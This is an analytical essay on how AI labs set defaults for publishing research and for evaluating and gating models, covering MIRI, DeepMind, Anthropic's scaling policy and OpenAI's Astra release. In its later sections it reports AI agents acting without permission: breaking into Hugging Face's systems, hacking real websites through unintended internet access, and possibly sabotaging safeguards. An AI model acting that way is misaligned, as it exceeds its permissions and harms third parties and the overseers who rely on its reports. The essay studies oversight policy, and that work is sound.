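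In most of the cases so far, the difficulty of changing the default was an obstacle, but here it was part of the benefit. Researchers can stop worrying about publication only if they trust that nobody will publish their ideas casually or under pressure.

The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own reports, including those of Soares, who favoured the policy. A retreat also takes people away from their usual meetings and e-mail, so the quiet may have helped as much as the secrecy. Soares thought people concentrated better when they didn't have to worry about an audience, though MIRI didn't consider this a major reason for the change.

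Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get feedback from outsiders and show donors that its work deserved support. It would also do less to help safety researchers elsewhere. He still expected research to go faster overall.

Some researchers kept publishing despite MIRI's closed default. When Evan Hubinger moved there after an internship at OpenAI, he and MIRI agreed that his research agenda was a reasonable exception, and he planned to try to publish anything that did not seem to pose a meaningful risk. A commenter on the announcement argued that a project should be made public without any bureaucracy if everyone on it thought it obviously should be, and expected the closed default to help mainly people who had doubts.

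Another researcher, whose work MIRI funded, wrote that the policy had no direct effect on them. They already published most of their work and didn't pursue lines of research that seemed likely to increase risk.

Both cases fit the prediction that people with firm views will negotiate out of a default or ignore it. But outsiders are also most likely to hear from such people, because they kept publishing. A MIRI researcher whose best results stayed internal could not easily point to them as evidence of the policy's downsides.

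Years later, in an online discussion about funding MIRI, someone asked for a concrete list of its recent outputs and spending, believing it had deliberately withheld most of its work. A MIRI employee replied that secrecy explained less than the questioner thought. The employee wrote that MIRI published some lists and budget figures but mainly sought donors who would back unusual experiments without a full justification of each one. The employee also mentioned a research push in 2020 and 2021 that "didn't pan out".

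It is hard to say whether the closed default contributed to that failure. Ambitious research often fails, and outside critics might have spotted a problem sooner or had nothing useful to add. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had told Axios that MIRI's decision was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences, but a closed default also keeps much of that data private. OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

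### DeepMind's stricter review

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the changes included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Generative AI includes Gemini, Google's main family of models.

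DeepMind researchers now had to persuade several people that a paper deserved publication, according to a blog post by Berkowitz. The Financial Times described the review as tougher, which suggests that DeepMind already had one. If so, DeepMind mostly made an existing default of not publishing harder to override. The embargo went further by keeping strategic papers private for months even if everyone eventually agreed to publish them.

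ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind managers held some papers for up to six months and refused others altogether. The refused papers contained sensitive information about Gemini or comparisons that made it look worse than its competitors. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites researchers who said DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

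According to Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. It also argued that researchers wasted less effort under the changes because they learned early what they could publish.

The number of papers can't settle the dispute, as a hypothetical lab shows. Its staff finish 400 papers a year, of which 100 are on strategic topics:

| What happens to strategic research | Published, first year | Published, third year | Refused, third year |
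|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Every strategic paper waits six months | 350 | 400 | 0 |
| Reviewers refuse half the strategic papers | 350 | 350 | 50 |
| Authors replace half their strategic projects with safer ones | 400 | 400 | 0 |

DeepMind's "hundreds of papers" would fit every row. An embargo reduces the total only in the first year, because after that the lab releases the previous year's papers while it holds back new ones. When authors switch to safer topics, the total doesn't fall, and only a count by topic would show the change.

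A delay can also do lasting harm to the author. If a rival has a 5 percent chance each month of publishing the same finding, a six-month embargo gives the rival about a 26 percent chance of publishing first. If that happens, the author loses most of the credit, though the public still gets the finding.

Seven scientists' accounts are good evidence that DeepMind held back some papers, and the company acknowledged that it was updating its publication policies. The accounts are weak evidence of how often this happened, because scientists whose managers refused a paper have more reason to talk to a reporter than colleagues whose papers came out on time. Anonymity protects the scientists' jobs, but it also prevents readers from finding out which papers were held back and whether there was a good reason.

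### Projects that researchers never start

A DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general ..." as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. The Transformer paper, which Google researchers published in 2017, introduced the design behind OpenAI's GPT models. The researcher was guessing about a hypothetical case, so the remark doesn't show that DeepMind refused to publish anything. But researchers who expect refusals may choose different projects, even if they're wrong to expect them.

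A small change in the chance of approval can change which project a researcher chooses. For example, a researcher might be choosing between a project worth 10 to them if the lab publishes it and nothing otherwise, and a second project worth 6 that is sure to be published. If the chance of approval is 70 percent, the first project is worth 7 on average, and the researcher picks it. If the chance falls to 50 percent, the first project is worth only 5 on average, and the researcher picks the second. The lab's records would contain no refusal, because the researcher never asked to publish the first project.

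DeepMind's defence of its policy implies that some of this happens, because early guidance can save researchers from wasted effort only if they drop or change work they would otherwise have done. Whether this is a loss depends on what they drop. Outsiders miss the result even if researchers run the experiments and skip only the write-up, and DeepMind misses it too if they drop the whole project.

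MIRI reported the opposite effect, with its researchers exploring more ideas once they no longer expected to publish them. The same closed default could have opposite effects on exploration at the two labs because MIRI's researchers saw publication as a risk they had to think about, whereas many DeepMind researchers saw it as a reward.

Researchers who want to publish can also leave. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, announced a move from DeepMind to Anthropic a month before the Financial Times report. Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool or exploit AI systems, had joined Google Brain (later merged into DeepMind) in 2018 because it was the best place to do research "in an open environment". The software developer Simon Willison, in a post also called *Career Update*, attributes the move partly to Carlini's frustration with how hard it was to publish at DeepMind. Carlini is named,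 unlike the seven people in the Financial Times report, but this is still one person's experience.

Departures like this make interviews with current staff misleading. If four people in a team of ten object to a new rule and three of the four leave, a survey of the remaining seven would find that 14 percent object, compared with 40 percent when the rule began. New recruits could lower the figure further, since people who care most about publishing may not apply.

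Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. The data don't show how many people left because of those rules.

Over the same period, competitors offered large pay packages and shares, morale fell, and DeepMind concentrated more on products. The comparison also starts almost two years before the Financial Times report. Publication rules may have contributed, but these figures would look much the same if they had not.

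### What staff may say about their employer

A lab's contracts can also set a default for what its researchers say in public. In November 2026, DeepMind staff in Britain protested against contract clauses that ban them for life from criticising Google. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), a summary of the Washington Post's reporting, traces the protest to Sofia Liguori, a research engineer. Liguori, who had resigned in October over Google's military work, told the BBC about deciding to ignore the ban. Colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, and dozens joined an internal discussion.

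Some of them had apparently not known about the clause or had forgotten it. If so, it can't have kept those people quiet before October. Publicity could make staff more cautious by making more of them aware of the ban, even as it puts pressure on Google to drop it.

Google told staff that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees. It removed the lifetime ban from new contracts but left existing ones unchanged. "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people," one employee told the Washington Post, as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. British law protects public-interest disclosures that meet certain conditions, including those made after a worker has left. A researcher who wants to speak therefore has to guess whether the law covers them and whether Google will keep its word.

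The clause remains the default for existing staff because it stays in their contracts unless Google amends them. Google can also withdraw an informal promise more easily than a signed amendment, so changing the old contracts, as employees demand, would make a practical difference even if Google has no plans to sue anyone.

A study could eventually compare former Google staff on the old and new contracts, as economists did with employees who joined before and after a change in pension defaults. If Google's promise has reassured everyone, former staff on either contract should criticise the company about equally often. But it will take years for enough new recruits to leave, and Google has not disclosed how many people have the old clause.

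### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators could publish findings that a lab's own staff can't. In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said they would welcome evaluators inside their companies with the same access as employees. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied with a letter that set conditions, including freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

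Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly promised the evaluators independence. Amodei wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies privately sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

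The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose that it has made large cuts.

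These arrangements have different defaults. When Anthropic must approve a new firm's report, the report stays private until Anthropic acts. A slow reply can delay the evaluator by months, even if Anthropic never refuses anything. Under the arrangement OpenAI described, the report is published with some details missing. Readers who know about the cuts can ask what was removed.

Anthropic's default is, in effect, closed at first and becomes open as trust grows. There are sensible reasons for this, since a new firm might misread a test or accidentally reveal a secret. But a new firm also has the most to lose by offending Anthropic, which decides whether to work with it again. The arrangement would be more convincing if the closed default ended at a fixed point, such as after the second report.

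Labs and evaluators are likely to have disputes even if both act in good faith. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that the information labs want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, a description of how a lab trained a model might explain why the model behaves dangerously but also help a competitor copy it.

An investigation of OpenAI shows that a company can influence a report without blocking it. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published a report on OpenAI agents that had acted without permission against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their researchers had spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand logs of the agents' activity, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

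OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. They wrote that, apart from the cuts they identified, they left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. They also praised the access they received.

This seems a reasonably good result for openness, because a critical report appeared and its authors disclosed the company's role. The changes in emphasis and tone are harder to assess, because the company's comments may have corrected unfair passages or softened fair ones, and readers can't tell which without seeing the draft.

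### Which findings should stay private

The best argument for a closed default is that publication is permanent. A lab can release a private finding later, but it can't take back a published one that has helped somebody build a weapon. Soares also valued being able to share a finding with only a few trusted groups, which is impossible once the finding is public.

That argument depends on somebody revisiting the decision. Soares acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited, the less time other researchers would have to build on its work, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it. Busy researchers may also keep postponing the decision, as employees do with pension forms. An embargo with an end date is better in this respect than an open-ended default, provided the paper comes out when the embargo ends without new approvals.

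Both organisations wanted to avoid helping others make progress, but for different reasons. MIRI feared that anyone's progress towards more powerful AI could be dangerous, while DeepMind's scientists described an effort to protect the company's competitive position. Both concerns apply to a paper that explains how to build a much more capable model, but a comparison in which Gemini does badly would mainly threaten DeepMind's competitive position. The comparison would probably teach rivals little about building a better model, and it could help customers and safety researchers, so the public has little reason to want it kept private.

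A paper on weaknesses in a competitor's model is a harder case because attackers could exploit those weaknesses. That risk is a reason to warn the competitor and wait for a fix, which may take weeks or months, but it doesn't justify withholding the paper permanently.

Advocates of openness can also overstate what a restriction covers. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and more than 2 million researchers have used its second version, according to Sherwood News. But the reported embargo applied to strategic papers on generative AI, so it might not have covered a biology tool like AlphaFold.

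The case for openness is strongest for safety research. Carlini argued that no single organisation will be able to work out how to make AI safe, so researchers need to discuss their work now. A lab that keeps a safety method private may protect its own models while competitors release models without it. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes before the lab relies on the method.

A lab could therefore use a closed default for findings that might help someone cause serious harm, and an open one for safety methods and for flaws in its own models. Much would then depend on who classifies each paper. If a product manager can label an embarrassing result "strategic", the closed default will apply even if the result poses little danger.

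## Evaluation requirements at AI labs

Labs have to classify models as well as papers, deciding whether a new model needs testing and whether its results put it over a capability threshold. Many developers have a standing rule that makes testing the default. Anthropic has an unusually full public record of how such a rule works in practice, because it has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy repeatedly since 2023 and given reasons for most of the changes.

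### What a testing rule has to settle

An evaluation rule needs a trigger, the event that makes an evaluation due. A calendar trigger is easy to check, but a much stronger model can arrive the week after a test. A compute trigger follows progress more closely. It usually counts effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. But it misses improvements made after training, such as new tools for the model to use. A lab can also test every new model, but then someone has to decide how different a model must be to count as new.

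The rule also has to cover models used inside the lab. If a lab requires testing only when it plans to release a model, its own staff can use the model for months before anyone has to test it.

Evaluators may also clear a dangerous model if they put too little effort into testing it. To draw out a model's full ability, they use elicitation techniques such as best-of-N sampling, in which the model attempts a task N times and the evaluators keep the best attempt. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 10 percent of independent attempts has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Evaluators who allow only one attempt per task would therefore greatly underestimate what a patient user could get from the model.

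From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required it to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, so unclear results counted against the model by default. The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold and had the stronger safeguards in place.

### Triggers at three labs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began by tying new tests to fixed increases in compute. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. All three have since moved away from fixed multiples.

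| Framework | What makes testing or reporting due |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fourfold increase, or six months of improvements made after training |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A planned release of a frontier model, or a substantial advance in an AI agent, even one for internal use |
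| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Regular tests, with no fixed multiple |

Outsiders can easily check OpenAI's main trigger, a launch, but its trigger for internal agents depends on the company's own view of what counts as substantial. DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on alert thresholds, which are test scores meant to warn that a model could reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. This is a sensible way to decide how often to test, but outsiders can't tell when a "regular" test is late. Anthropic's reports have a calendar deadline that anyone can check.

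### The late evaluation and the longer interval

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short, and what it did about each:

| Shortfall | Response |
|---|---|
| The latest evaluations finished three days after the three-month limit | Extended the interval to six months |
| Staff replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy | Reworded the policy to remove the ambiguity |
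| Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as best-of-N or prompting the model to reason step by step | Began tracking these gaps |
| Tests in one domain were not designed to establish a sixfold safety buffer | Replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates |

Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. It said the longer interval was meant to improve testing. Staff had used the three extra days to improve their elicitation, and the old schedule had made teams favour frequent testing over thorough testing, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weak elicitation supports this explanation, since a rushed team is likely to skip work on elicitation.

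The same record could also mean that Anthropic bent the rule to fit what its staff were already doing. In three of the four cases, the company mainly changed the policy, which can improve a compliance record without any change in practice. In the fourth, which concerned elicitation, it mainly promised to change its practice.

Both readings can be true. One could tell which matters more by comparing how thorough the tests were before and after October 2024. If the teams used the extra time for stronger elicitation, the change improved the evaluations even though it loosened the rule.

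The missing buffer was a bigger problem than the three days. The buffer was supposed to ensure that a model that passed its tests would stay below the threshold even if effective compute grew sixfold. At ninefold growth a year, the rate Anthropic uses to illustrate the pace of progress, effective compute takes almost ten months to grow sixfold, so a six-month interval would have been short enough with a real sixfold buffer, at least for progress in training. But Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, and without one, nobody could know whether even three months was short enough.

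Outsiders know about these shortfalls because Anthropic published them. A lab that never reviewed its own compliance would look better on paper.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

The people who judge an evaluation's results usually work for the company that will bear the consequences. Suppose a lab's managers put the harm from wrongly clearing a dangerous model at 100, counting harm to both the public and the company. If adequate safeguards cost 10 on the same scale, it makes sense to declare the threshold crossed whenever the model has more than a 10 percent chance of being over it. If crossing the threshold instead means stopping work, at a cost of 80, the same managers will declare it crossed only when the chance exceeds 80 percent. With the same test results, a model with a 30 percent chance of being over the threshold would get safeguards in the first case and be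 cleared in the second.

Nobody in this example lies about the evidence, but in practice the burden may also influence how people interpret it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) described "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He led the 2026 rewrite of the policy and did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

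The pressure came from the policy's higher thresholds, which people at Anthropic generally understood to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought models could well reach these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Declaring that a model had reached one of these thresholds would have been very damaging to the company, with little clear benefit to the public.

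Anthropic responded by reducing the consequences of evaluation results. Its February 2026 policy rewrite dropped the implied commitment to pause and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Karnofsky expects this to make honest reporting easier because a frank conclusion no longer forces the company to stop. GovAI's researchers also thought it better to be open about constraints than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow.

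A declaration that places little burden on a lab may also do little to change its behavior. A lab could instead keep the heavier consequences and let someone who doesn't bear them, such as an outside reviewer, make the decision. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, relays the sharper objection that if a company can't trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in self-governance has failed. This is a fair criticism of relying on voluntary rules, but it doesn't show that keeping the old rule would have produced more honest measurements.

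### Reports that don't depend on the threshold

Before the rewrite, Anthropic had already found a way to make its threshold for AI research capability matter less. A model would cross this threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to make a detailed case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced them.

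By late 2025, the company was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. These reports assess whether a model might secretly undermine the work or the safeguards of the people using it. The company determined that its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that such decisions involved more subjective judgment than it would like.

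Under the old rule, Anthropic had to do the analysis only if it declared that a model had crossed the threshold. The promise required a similar analysis by default for any clearly more capable model, so staff could no longer avoid the work by deciding that a borderline model fell just short. Deciding whether a model is "clearly more capable" still takes judgment, but it is easier than deciding whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

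Anthropic kept the promise for Opus 4.6, publishing the report on 10 February 2026, after the model's launch. The system card, released at launch, described the report as already prepared and soon to be published. Decision-makers could therefore have read the report before the launch, but it is unclear whether it affected the launch.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one in its rewritten policy and no longer promised the detailed case that went with the old one. Opus 4.6 can't have been the original reason for the new policy, because Karnofsky had been pushing for it for about a year. The timing still looks convenient, since the company had just described the old threshold as increasingly hard to rule out.

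### Risk Reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic has had to produce a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all its publicly released models and some it uses only internally. In each report, the company must estimate the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also review its internal deployments since the last report and discuss whether the decisions to deploy still seem reasonable.

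Anthropic published the first report in February. The second came out on 14 August, just inside the six-month limit, and ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required a report to include internal models that the company judged could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Since July, the comparison has been with models in earlier Risk Reports, and the only risks that count are those from automated research and from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. Both versions automatically include any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

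Apart from that automatic case, an internal model stays out of the report unless somebody decides it belongs there. When Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days from that decision to publish an analysis. If staff begin using a model in March and the company decides in late May, it can publish in early June without breaking the rule.

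The July version also lets each report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The August report describes the company as of 15 July. If Anthropic began using a new internal model the next day, a full report might not cover it until mid-February 2027, seven months later. A separate analysis would come sooner only if Anthropic considered the model significantly riskier.

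Mowshowitz thought reports every three to six months were slow for a company releasing models about every two months, but worried less after noticing that major new models get their own analysis. Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model it announced in April. That analysis, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), came out on 7 April, and Anthropic corrected it three days later. One correction clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

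Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review, and Anthropic must say so if it removes material from a public report. Another change restricted internal access to the unredacted report, which Anthropic was originally supposed to show to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to show that version to at least 200 people and can give the rest a lightly redacted one.

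Two of the amendments reworded the threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the pace means growing 81-fold in a year, which would normally take two years. The July version clarifies that the overall pace has to rise. If progress without AI tools had slowed to a third of its old rate and the tools tripled it, the overall pace would be unchanged and the model would not cross the threshold on this test.

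Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and steady progress isn't a sign of that. This is a reasonable way to define the danger, but it means AI could take over much of a lab's research without the lab crossing the threshold, as long as research was getting harder at the same time. The wording of a threshold may also be a poor guide to what a lab will do. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz expects labs to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold.

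The August report at least gives outsiders a number to follow. Anthropic tested whether models could diagnose problems that its own researchers had solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview solved reliably. According to Mowshowitz, an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, up from 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5, and the company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. If Anthropic keeps the test and the 85 percent mark unchanged, a model that reaches that mark will be harder to explain away.

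### Decisions that evaluations changed

Publishing a report doesn't show that it changed anyone's decision. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and finished its pilot sabotage report on the model that October, using evidence up to August, so the report couldn't have affected the release. The report was useful practice, but Anthropic described it in the text as "not currently load-bearing" under the policy, meaning that no decision depended on it.

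A review can also change a report without changing the company's plans. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February Risk Report on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on a draft internal review and on answers to more than two dozen questions. This is good evidence that Anthropic took the review seriously, but it isn't evidence that the company trained or deployed any model differently.

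The best evidence of a changed decision comes from May 2025. Anthropic could no longer make a strong case from its tests that its newest model posed little risk of helping novices make biological or chemical weapons, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Because its policy treated doubt as a reason for caution, the company switched on stronger safeguards called ASL-3, including filters that block dangerous requests. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. If the policy had required such evidence before adding safeguards, Anthropic might still have been waiting to add them.

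This is the clearest case so far of a default inside an AI lab changing a decision. But it is also consistent with the incentive problem, because the company could launch the model with the safeguards in place. A lab that declares a threshold crossed when it can implement the safeguards might not declare one crossed when the only safeguard is to stop.

The requirement also changed what staff worked on. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse without something like the policy. Researchers prioritized the filters largely because of the policy, which also helped coordinate teams with different managers and priorities. Later, when people proposed exemptions or changes to the filters, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain them in its next report, so the report could affect decisions before it was written. These are an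 insider's recollections, and there is no similar company without the policy for comparison, but they describe specific changes in the work.

Karnofsky was less sure that all this effort was worthwhile. The policy also led Anthropic to focus on preventing theft of its models, perhaps leaving less effort for many smaller security improvements. A required evaluation can therefore change decisions without making the most useful decisions more likely.

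The May 2025 decision also did not reach everything it should have. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that the August report disclosed. For eleven months, contractors who gave feedback on the company's models used them without the biological weapons filters, because their traffic carried an "internal use" label that exempted it automatically. According to Mowshowitz, about 50,000 people were involved. Anthropic had changed its decision on safeguards, but an older software default kept them from covering these conversations.

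The August report reached more worrying conclusions than the first, but it is weaker evidence of changed decisions. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The company did not slow development broadly in response, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This doesn't prove that the company ignored its own report, because continuing may be the right decision when the risk is "low".

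Anthropic also has no plans to release Model 2, but that decision is hard to attribute to an evaluation. Mowshowitz suggests that the company may have built the model for internal work, may consider it too dangerous to release, or may want to avoid speeding up its competitors. Only the second explanation would mean that evidence of risk kept the model private.

Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before wide internal use, and the review may have affected how staff got access to it. The company first deployed the model only in places with better controls, though it might have planned this limited start anyway. The review was short and consisted mostly of discussions, and much of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. But it came before the decision it was meant to inform, so it had a better chance of affecting that decision than a report published months later.

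Even a timely evaluation can't inform a decision if nobody notices what happened in it. Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old logs. Its rule on when to test did not ensure that anyone would read them.

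## Deployment gates at AI labs

A deployment gate is meant to guarantee that nobody can use a model until someone has considered its evaluation results, which is when those results are most likely to affect a decision. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026, partly under written rules and partly because their leaders chose to. Because of their gates, the labs completed difficult safety work that took weeks or months, but Anthropic changed the rule when the work could have taken years.

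### What each gate does with unclear evidence

A deployment gate can either release a model unless somebody stops it or hold the model until somebody clears it. Both kinds of gate let a clearly safe model through and block a clearly dangerous one, so the choice between them matters only when the evidence is unclear.

Suppose a lab reviews 100 models. Its tests show that 50 are safe and 10 are dangerous. The other 40 get unclear results, and 10 of them are in fact dangerous.

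| Arrangement | Models that go into use | Dangerous models in use | Harmless models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceeds unless stopped | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Waits unless cleared, and reviewers hold every unclear case | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Waits unless cleared, but reviewers clear 80 percent of unclear cases | 82 | 8 | 6 |

The strict gate blocks every dangerous model, but it also blocks 30 harmless ones, which puts pressure on reviewers to clear doubtful cases. If they give in, as in the last row, the strict gate lets through nearly as many dangerous models as the loose one.

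*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) discusses gates that require a safety case, an argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects that reviewers would have to rely on their own judgment while companies pushed to continue, and that dangerous models could go into use "with a stamp of approval". The labs' record is still too short to confirm or refute this prediction.

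The same choice comes up after a model is in use. Suppose monitoring software flags something an AI agent is doing, and staff need an hour to find out whether it matters. If the default is to let the agent continue until they confirm a problem, it works for the whole hour. If the default is to pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, it stops after 30 minutes without anyone having to prove that something is wrong.

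That rule has a drawback too, because it interrupts harmless work. If 95 of every 100 alarms are false and staff can clear 80 percent of the false ones in time, the lab will pause 19 harmless activities along with the 5 real problems. A lab that finds this too disruptive can improve the alarms or hire more people to check them, without changing what happens when the half hour runs out.

### OpenAI holds back Astra

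The first real test of OpenAI's strictest gate came in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's training, although Astra had not been involved in the break-in. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better and expand its monitoring.

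On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Staff had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

On 18 August, many research workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity still had to meet the tougher standard before they could resume, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. In the meantime, it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted a large run on 28 August.

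By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI announced at the same time that its safeguards were now good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

For 25 days, OpenAI suspected but had not established that Astra was over the threshold. If the framework's default had been to let work continue until the evidence was conclusive, the paused research could have gone on during that time under the old security controls.

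The two-week training pause is harder to credit to the framework. *Path to Astra* ties the pause to the break-in, while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives Astra's possible abilities as a second reason. A lab with no capability thresholds might also have stopped training after its agents attacked another company.

OpenAI acknowledged delaying parts of Astra's development and release, but without an original launch date, outsiders also can't tell how long the gate delayed the launch. The company considered the safeguards ready within four weeks, so it didn't have to choose between its rule and its product for long. As with Anthropic's decision to switch on stronger safeguards in May 2025, the case doesn't show what the company would do if adequate safeguards were years away.

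The safeguards seem to have improved. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also initially limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. A gate that allows staged release puts less pressure on reviewers, because they can hold back the riskiest uses without blocking the whole launch.

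### Gates and monitoring inside OpenAI

OpenAI also added a gate for its own staff. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking" evaluation of a model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) before anyone uses the model internally. Researchers should be less likely to skip this test than one required only on paper, because skipping it delays their access to the model. The gate's strictness will depend on the pass mark and on who can waive the test.

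Unlike a deployment gate, monitoring lets an agent act unless the system stops it. In August, OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. When it released the model, it extended monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, at a "significant compute cost".

Covering all activity means nobody has to decide which activities look risky enough to watch. It also removes the kind of exemption that left Anthropic's contractors without biological weapons filters for eleven months. But the cost grows with every new user, so a company that needs to save money will have a reason to narrow the coverage.

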